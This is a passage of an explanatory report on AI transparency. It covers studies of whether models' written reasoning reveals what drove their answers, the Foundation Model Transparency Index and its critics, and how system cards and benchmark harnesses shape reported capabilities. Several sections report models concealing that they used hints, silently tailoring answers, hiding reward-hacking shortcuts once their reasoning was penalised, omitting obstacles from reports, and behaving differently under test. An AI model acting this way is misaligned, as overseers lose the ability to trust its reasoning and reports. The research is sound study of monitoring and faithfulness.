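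| Hint | Cases where the answer switched | Search plus panel | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

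The two methods disagreed most on the professor hint. In 883 cases the search and panel found an acknowledgement and the separate judge did not, while the reverse happened twice. The choice of method also changed the rankings, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B placing first under one and seventh under the other.

Young concludes that rates from studies that use different judges are not meaningfully comparable, and recommends reporting a range of results from several methods. The stricter question seems more useful to a person who wants to contest a decision. A loan applicant who was refused because of his address gains little from a letter that mentions the address in passing but attributes the refusal to his income.

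The test also can't show whether a model switched answers because of the hint or by chance, and no judge can fix this, because Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. A model torn between B and C might have switched after any change to the wording, in which case its reasoning omitted nothing important. Running each version many times would show how often the model switches by chance.

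A good result also supports only a narrow conclusion. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint, the researcher learns that it disclosed one influence, which she planted herself. The reasoning could still misdescribe everything else that influenced the answer.

### Cues hidden in emails and notes

In everyday use, a language model may pick up cues from documents it retrieves while working. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. The prompt either stated the user's preference in a summary or included raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.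 This material appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models mentioned it less often when the cue came from a tool instead of the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The cue had the same wording in the message and the tool output, so its location affected how often models mentioned the tailoring. The average difference between message and tool output ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

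This rate doesn't measure how often a model tailors its answers. Suppose one model follows a cue in 60% of cases and admits it in 70% of those. It tailors 18% of its answers without admitting it (60% × 30%). Another model follows the cue in 10% of cases and admits it in 10% of those, so it tailors 9% of its answers without admitting it. The second model's reasoning is much less faithful, but its users would receive half as many such answers. OLMo's results with tool outputs resemble the second model's, since it rarely followed the cue and rarely admitted it when it did.

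Asking models to be more open didn't reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference in silent tailoring between cues in tools and cues in the user's message for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently tailored more answers when the cue was in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

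### Contradictions and altered reasoning

Hints are artificial, and models might behave better without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again with the rivers swapped, and support each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still sometimes failed.

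Researchers can also tamper with the model's written reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and then let the model finish. If the lender's model writes that an applicant owes $10,000 and a researcher changes this to $90,000, the decision should become less favourable if the model relies on what it wrote. If the decision never changes, the written step probably had little effect on it. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, in which the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

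### How a model added two numbers

These tests compare a model's words with its behaviour. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) goes beyond behaviour and follows the calculations inside a model, including those it uses to add 36 and 59.

The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, while the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

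The school method is correct, so a reader who checked every step would have found nothing wrong. A hint test would also have missed the false explanation, because such a test checks whether a model leaves out an outside influence, and here the model described a different procedure from the one it had used. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its parameters until its answers were right.

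The tracing method in *Circuit Tracing* uses a copy of the model in which more readable components replace some of the original parts. Those parts are hard to read because a single artificial neuron may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers train the new components to imitate the parts they replace, then graph how the components affect one another and the output for one prompt. They can check the graph by suppressing a component's counterpart in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.

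The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, and it can be wrong wherever the replacement imitates the model poorly. The readable components also do not replace *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so the graph does not explain why the model used one word and ignored another.

Each trace also covers only one prompt. The addition trace doesn't show how the model adds longer numbers, let alone how it would judge a loan application. Even a short prompt can take a person hours to analyse, so a bank couldn't trace every loan refusal. An investigator might use tracing on a few disputed decisions, or to check whether a quicker test had missed something.

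### When training penalises the reasoning

A company might try to improve a model's behaviour by penalising any reasoning that mentions bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally discovered the effect this can have.

During training, an automatic grader rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model can learn shortcuts that earn the reward without completing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write one that stores the answers to the grader's test questions instead of calculating them. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

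Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which contains the details. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose in line with the signs.

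| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model took about a quarter more shortcuts than before, and it took four times as many without mentioning them. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the fall is plausible, because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the training did not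 distinguish between the two.

A reasoning trace can thus become less informative when developers optimise it. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same danger would arise if regulators or customers rewarded companies for reasoning that looked clean.

Training can also improve faithfulness if it has a different target. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, some of them wrong. The paper tested four changes to the training meant to make the model's answer depend on its written reasoning rather than directly on the hint. All four made the model mention the hints much more often, and one also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. This is encouraging, though arithmetic with planted hints is much simpler than most work people give language models.

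### Tasks that a model cannot do silently

Reasoning traces can still help people monitor a model, especially on difficult tasks. A typical language model performs a limited number of sequential steps for each word it produces. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. The written reasoning is then part of the calculation, so a model that left out the important steps would often fail.

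On this view, the hint tests cover the cases where reasoning matters least. A model can copy an answer from a hint without any working. An agent that planned to break into a computer system over several hours would have much more trouble keeping the plan out of its notes.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that leading models can do some useful calculation that leaves no readable trace in their text. But the models performed better with ordinary written reasoning.

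The Gemini run also gives some support to monitoring a model's reasoning. After the training had made the reasoning less informative, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught many of them, though the absence of a mention would not have proved that the model had behaved well.

How much a model's reasoning helps a monitor depends on the case. Gema and colleagues asked a monitoring program to spot answers tailored to someone's politics, with and without access to the models' reasoning. They measured how often it rated a random tailored answer as more suspicious than a random untailored one, where guessing would give 50%. With the reasoning, the monitor scored between 71% and 73%. The reasoning added at most two percentage points when the cue to the person's politics was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when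 the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points in every condition. Tailoring an answer to someone's politics takes little reasoning, so these small gains fit the view that seeing a model's reasoning helps most on hard tasks.

The argument also depends on how companies build their models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. A model that can repeat its internal calculations as often as it needs to may be able to solve hard problems without writing down the steps. People would then have much less reason to expect its written reasoning to be informative.

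Even for current models, the argument is more useful to supervisors of long, complex tasks than to people who receive a decision. A language model can approve or reject a loan application without writing out any reasoning. If it then writes an explanation, nothing about the task ensures that the stated reasons determined the decision.

### What a standard would have to test

All 12 models in Young's study produced reasoning, so all would satisfy a standard that only required an explanation. Depending on the model, that reasoning disclosed the use of hints about 40% to 90% of the time. Tests like Young's could catch some of the false answers that an IEEE 7001 assessor might miss, and could help a court check whether a company had explained the procedure "actually applied", as the CJEU requires.

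A standard also has to specify which text it covers. Young searched the models' reasoning and final replies separately for hint-related words, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing the admission. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt asked only for an answer to a multiple-choice question, and a short reply has no room for reasons. Either way, an applicant who receives only the reply would miss most of the disclosures in the reasoning.

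An auditor could adapt the hint test to the decisions a standard covers. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications and write refusal letters. The auditor takes 1,000 past applications, changes only the address in each, and runs the model several times on both versions to rule out chance. The new address turns approval into refusal in 40 cases, and 10 of those refusal letters give the address as a reason. The letters therefore disclose the role of the address in 25% of the cases where it decides the outcome. If the test required only that applicants receive an explanation, all 40 letters would pass.

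Such an audit needs access to the model but not to its internal workings, so a bank could allow it without publishing anything. The result would apply only to the model, the factor and the rules used to judge the letters, so the auditor would have to report all three along with the percentage.

The audit would find only the influence of factors that the auditor thought to vary. If the bank knew that she always varied the address, it could train the model to mention addresses and leave the rest of each letter just as unreliable. She would learn more if she kept the list of factors secret until the test and changed it each time.

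## Scoring companies' transparency with a single number

An auditor who tests refusal letters gets a percentage for one model and one factor. Buyers, journalists and legislators who compare companies often want a single score for everything each company discloses. Social scientists produce such scores with a *composite index*, which combines many *indicators* using chosen weights. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines measures of health, education and income to rank countries.

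The fullest attempt to score AI companies' transparency with a single number is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton first published in October 2023. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about a company's disclosures on its flagship model, and each yes earns one point. The index covers design disclosure but not decision explanations, which *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025) treats as a separate subject. A bank could therefore build its lending system on a model that scored 100 and still be unable to tell applicants why it refused them loans.

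### A hundred questions worth a point each

In the 2025 list, 34 questions are about what went into the model ("upstream"), such as data, human labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its design, capabilities and risks. The remaining 36 are about what happens "downstream", such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company earns one point for disclosing the energy used in the final training run and one for disclosing its terms of use.

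Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they scored companies for the third edition:

1. They asked 23 companies to report what they disclosed on each indicator. Seven agreed.
2. They compiled reports on six others from public documents, because they considered those companies too important to leave out.
3. Two researchers separately scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
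4. Each company received its provisional score and could correct mistakes or disclose more. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average at this stage, and by 19 for the Israeli company AI21 Labs.
5. They published the final reports and scores.

In the second step, a company can lose a point for a fact that it published somewhere the researchers didn't look. As a check, they had an AI agent run the same search. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and for an average of 8, it missed information that they had found.

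A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. One that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so the 2025 rules give it the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know. A developer can usually also earn the point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as it is clear about the contract. These rules are fair to developers, but a company that scores 95 may have disclosed fewer than 95 of the facts.

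### Results from three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 14–95 |

The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the official results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

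In that edition IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to other businesses. The other companies were Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Wan and colleagues also give scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit their average of 40.69.

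Companies scored lowest, on average, for disclosing the properties of their training data (15% of the available points), how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects (29%). Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Such overlap may inflate the model's score. All 13 companies did publish their terms of use and a log of changes.

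Copyright lawsuits and competition give developers reasons for this secrecy, but they don't make disclosure impossible. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM even disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. That model is small compared with those of the leading laboratories, though, so IBM may have had less to lose by publishing its costs.

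### Where the 17 points went

The index's average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as a decline in transparency, while noting that the questions had changed. Most of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
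| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged 63. The four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. Replacing the first group with the second lowered the index's average by about 11 points, regardless of whether any company changed its practices.

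The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by an average of about 6 points. Two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. Among the other seven, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, which almost offset the falls at the remaining five, including a 29-point fall at Meta.

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, against 25 for the rest. Writing a report lets a company publish facts that no search would have found, such as how it organises its staff. But the companies that wrote reports may also have been more open already. To test this, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as downloadable weights, where it should hardly matter who writes the report. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. This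 gap is much narrower than the one in total scores, so who writes the report probably matters a great deal, though six indicators are not many.

The questions also became harder. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted versions of old ones, and 55 were new. Previously, a company could earn a point for a clear but incomplete description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

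The companies' answers to individual questions are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, and it published no technical report. The researchers picked out these examples, so they don't show how much the industry as a whole stopped disclosing.

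The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, is easier to interpret because the questions stayed the same. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Some of the remaining increase may reflect facts that were already public in 2023 but the researchers missed.

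### BLOOM-Z at 85 and GPT-4 at zero

Within weeks, Lambert (2023) and his co-authors SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron attacked the first edition in detail in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. They argue that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, which they consider different from transparency. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, hosts a corrected version of the critique.

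Their main example is BLOOM-Z, a language model from the open research collaboration BigScience. The index gave it 53. According to the critics, the scorers overlooked facts in a paper that the model's documentation linked to, including who owned the computers. The scorers also took off points for questions that made no sense for a model anyone could download. For instance, BigScience could not report how many people the model affected because nobody tracked its users. After correcting for these problems, the critics gave BLOOM-Z 85. The critics acknowledge that they had all worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, but anyone can check whether a fact is in a published paper.

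GPT-4, by contrast, scored 48 on the index even though OpenAI had declined to describe the model's size, hardware, data or training method in its technical report. The critics say it would score zero on a transparency index written for researchers.

Both scores are defensible because they suit different audiences. A researcher who wants to reproduce GPT-4 or study its training data can do almost nothing with OpenAI's terms of service. A company that builds a product on GPT-4 needs to know what uses OpenAI forbids and how it handles customers' data, and OpenAI had published some of that. The company could wrongly conclude from a score of zero that OpenAI had disclosed nothing useful, while the researcher could wrongly conclude from a score of 48 that it had disclosed about half of what she needed.

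The critics also objected that releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only 3 points out of 100, one for the weights and two for access to the data. This objection is harder to answer. The index's creators replied that releasing weights helps a developer with six indicators, but the critics checked these and found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights.

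The list also weighted topics unequally, even though each question was worth the same number of points. It had one question on whether outsiders could search the training data and another on whether they could access it directly. Someone with direct access can also search the data, so the two questions are levels of one scale, and splitting them doubled the topic's weight.

The critics also doubt that a company becomes more transparent by writing about the harm its product might do. They compare this to a gun company that hands out leaflets about firearm injuries. The comparison is a fair objection to vague warnings but not to test results, since a hospital choosing a model would find a measured error rate at least as useful as the size of the training data, and probably more useful.

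### Writing to the scoresheet

The critics' last worry is that companies will focus on raising their scores. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They expect the index to become "pay-to-win" because a rich company could hire staff to write a document for every question without changing its practices or disclosing much. Small developers and independent researchers would fall behind.

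Later results give this prediction mixed support. For the 2025 edition, the researchers supplied an example of a satisfactory answer to each question, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the example's format. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95. But IBM also gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, which it could not have done just by hiring writers.

Richer companies have not always ranked higher either. Google, Amazon and Meta could easily afford the staff but scored between 31 and 41, while two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. A company that sells to other businesses has more to gain, because its customers take on some of the risk from its models and ask about that risk.

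Some companies now say they are withholding information where they previously left the answer blank. Anthropic did this for 27 indicators in 2025, saying the information was proprietary. Google did so for 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that someone could use details of its training data to plant harmful material in it. These answers earn no points, but regulators can learn from them which arguments they would have to answer before requiring disclosure.

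### The authors' defence and their revisions

Bommasani and colleagues anticipated several of these criticisms. They accept that an index can be reductive and subjective, and that companies may game it. They reply that it turns a vague concept into concrete questions that the public can follow, and that repeating it encourages companies to improve. They publish every indicator, score and justification, which lets readers apply their own weights and helps them check for favouritism. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not influence the scores.

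Revising an index is normal. The United Nations changed the Human Development Index several times in response to academic criticism, and people still use it widely. For the 2025 edition of the transparency index, the researchers asked outside experts to review the new questions, and Lambert was one of them. They made several changes that bear on the critique:

- A company can claim that outsiders can reproduce its tests only if it publishes the code and prompts.
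- Questions about data sources cover only the five largest of each kind, because companies had disclosed nothing when asked for all of them.
- A developer no longer has to lose points for facts that only its cloud supplier knows.
- The paper reports how much scores changed after companies responded, which the critics had said was missing from the first edition.

The balance of the list changed less. Releasing the weights still earns one point. So does giving an outsider access to the data, describing the data well enough for others to replicate it, or releasing the code to train and run the model. A developer that did all four would earn four points, the same as for disclosing its terms of use, change log, product plans and main distribution channels.

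The 2025 scores also lack the error bars the critics had asked for. The two scorers initially disagreed on 138 decisions, or nearly 11 per company. They then resolved each disagreement, so the final scores don't show which points were doubtful. Google finished only 2 points ahead of Amazon, and deciding a couple of disputed questions differently could have reversed their order.

### How the weights choose the winner

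Even with better questions, a single score would need weights. Suppose a bank is choosing between two lending systems, and an assessor has scored each from 0 to 100 on design disclosure and decision explanation. System A scores 90 for design disclosure and 20 for decision explanation, while System B scores 50 and 70.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55 | 60 | B |
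| 70% design disclosure, 30% decision explanation | 69 | 56 | A |
| Lower of the two scores | 20 | 50 | B |
| Design disclosure only | 90 | 50 | A |

Under the second rule, A's score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, and B's is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 56. A leads by 40 points on design disclosure, and B leads by 50 on decision explanation. If *w* is the weight on design disclosure, A wins when 40*w* > 50(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 5/9 (about 56%). An assessor could therefore change the winner from B to A by raising the weight from 55% to 57%, with no new information about either system.

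As with the levels of IEEE 7001, the right weight depends on who the score is for. A regulator who wants to inspect the bank's model would prefer A, while refused applicants would prefer B. Even equal weights amount to a judgement that both audiences matter equally. The last rule in the table gives decision explanations no weight, as does the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The third rule uses a system's lowest score as its overall score, so A's excellent documentation cannot make up for its poor explanations. A similar approach is to set a minimum for each part and reject any system that misses one. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) recommends such minimums for buyers and for safety-critical uses. Its AI Pluralism Index covers participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, and it advises buyers to check each of the four scores as well as the overall score.

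Setting minimums also takes judgement. If the bank requires at least 40 on both parts, only B passes. At 60 neither passes, and at 15 both do. Taking the lower score assumes that 50 for design disclosure is as good as 50 for decision explanation, although the two scores come from different questions. It can also be harsh, since a system with scores of 100 and 19 would rank below one with 20 and 20. A minimum makes most sense when a buyer can say what goes wrong below it, for example if the bank could no longer give applicants the reasons the law requires.

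Mushkani also treats missing evidence differently. Suppose an assessor checks a company against ten indicators. The company meets four and fails three, and the assessor finds no evidence about the other three. Counting the unknowns as failures gives 40%, ignoring them gives 57% (4 out of 7), and counting them as passes gives 70%. Mushkani reports all three figures, so a reader can see how much the score depends on the missing evidence. He advises cautious buyers to use the lowest.

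### Rankings that survive any weights

If one company discloses everything that another does, and something more, it scores at least as high under any set of weights, as long as no disclosure lowers a company's score. This relation is called *dominance*.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in 2025 came close to dominance. The two companies had the same result on 85 indicators. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, and OpenAI earned 2 that Anthropic did not, one for its programme to reward people who report flaws and the other for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those 2 indicators outweighed the other 13, so they would have to count, on average, more than 6.5 times as much. A customer who cared mainly about deleting data might choose such weights, but few other people would.

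Readers can check the other pairs because Wan and colleagues publish how often each pair of companies had the same result. If two companies differ on *d* indicators and the leader is ahead by *L* points, let *a* be the number of points only the leader has and *b* the number only the other company has. Then *a* + *b* = *d* and *a* − *b* = *L*, so *b* = (*d* − *L*)/2. IBM and OpenAI differed on 60 indicators and IBM led by 60 points, so *b* is zero, which means IBM disclosed everything on the list that OpenAI did.

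By this calculation, IBM dominated nine of the other twelve companies, and the remaining three (Anthropic, Writer and AI21 Labs) each earned only one or two points that IBM did not. IBM's first place therefore depends very little on making every question worth one point. It could still depend on the choice of questions, since a new question might favour another company.

The rest of the ranking is much less secure. The 13 companies form 78 pairs, and one company dominates the other in only 10 of them. IBM dominates nine companies, and AI21 Labs dominates Mistral. In the other 68 pairs, each company earned at least one point that the other did not. OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, scored 35 and 32 but differed on 47 indicators, with 25 points going only to OpenAI and 22 only to DeepSeek.

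| Share of points earned | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and energy | 0% | 44% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 80% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

A researcher studying how companies build models would find DeepSeek far more transparent than OpenAI, while a safety regulator would conclude the opposite. Neither would learn much from OpenAI's 3-point lead in the overall score.

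### Getting companies to publish

The best argument for a single number is that companies respond to it. A low rank can make the news, which a list of 100 answers rarely does, and it gives employees who favour openness something to show their managers.

During the index's 2024 edition, AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model under review, and both AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed their carbon emissions from training for the first time. These disclosures came in reports that companies wrote specifically for the index, so the index very probably prompted them. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier review had found that 16 companies had promised the White House they would protect their weights, but 11 of them had published nothing about it.

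Bommasani and colleagues cite two precedents. The first is a study of a 2018 index that ranked 26 technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 of the companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. The second is from face recognition, where researchers found in 2017 that three commercial systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two systems that the researchers had not tested before had gaps about as large as the original ones. This comparison is stronger evidence than the interviews because it includes companies that had not yet faced public criticism. But the researchers had published a specific fault that engineers could fix, rather than a score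 that added up 100 different things, so the comparison supports publishing results more than it supports combining them into a single number.

The effect does not always last. The following year, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its emissions and the energy and computing power it had used. Companies can also decline to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. One that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

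The researchers scored some of the companies that had not submitted reports but left out ten others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. A company that expects a bad score might therefore decline to submit a report in the hope of not being scored. Scoring every important company from public documents would prevent this, but it would take more work and put companies that refuse to help at a disadvantage.

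The index could track change more reliably if each edition also reported an average for the same companies on the same questions. This matters for the next edition because European law has changed. Wan and colleagues matched their questions on training data to the template for the public summary that the AI Act requires, and they expect scores on those questions to rise. If the scores do rise, the law may be a bigger cause than the index.

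## Checking published capabilities and limits against the system in use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies points for publishing test results, but its scorers don't check whether those results describe the model customers are using. Suppose the bank assesses loan applications with a language model it rents from a developer over the internet. The developer has published a report on what the model can do and where it fails. Before relying on the report, the bank needs to know what the tests could show and whether the developer has changed the model since running them.

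### From model cards to system cards

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard document to accompany a model, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The format spread when Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, adopted it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 things that a card should explain, based largely on 26 AI ethics guidelines, and checks ten real cards for them.

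All ten cards described the quality of the model's data, training or test results. Six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate after release or how it protected the model from outside attacks. Developers wrote most about capabilities and reliability, and neglected explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. Ten cards are a small sample, but half came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so typical cards may well be worse.

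Developers of the leading commercial models now publish system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card OpenAI published in November for two new models. The card has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, resistance to misuse, security, internal use of the models, and how easily people can monitor them.

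OpenAI reported some unflattering results in that card. Both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The second finding makes the card's other results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does for customers.

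Developers publish much less about what happens after release. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a review of 13 companies by the non-profit Partnership on AI. The public knows more than ever about how people use foundation models, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

### One model with scores from 17.5% to 99.9%

A model's test result can depend heavily on the setup used. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the test's organisers, ARC Prize, as reporting that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

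The two setups differ in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, explains the difference. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

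ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with each harness at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapted one to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A customer who uses those features can expect results closer to the second column. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score, which could mislead a customer whose software works more like the standard harness.

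A model's failure at a task therefore doesn't prove that it can't do the task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI switched on two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and compress its history, the model solved all six levels.

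This matters most when a developer reports that a model failed at something dangerous. Even if the setup was as good as possible, the number of attempts limits what the failure shows. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail every attempt in about 5% of such tests (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 30,000 successes.

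A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If a model solves a problem whose answer it could not have seen before, it can solve that problem with at least one setup. Readers of a system card still need to know the model version, the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts to tell whether they should expect the same result.

### Claims that a model lacks something

Better setups and more attempts make it easier to find a capability. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no test of a model's outputs, however well designed, can establish that the model has no hidden objectives, that it will resist tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control, or that its capacity to cause a catastrophe stays within some limit.

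An argument published in May compares a model that has no hidden objective with one that has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. Both produce the same test results, so a developer can't tell from the results which model it has built.

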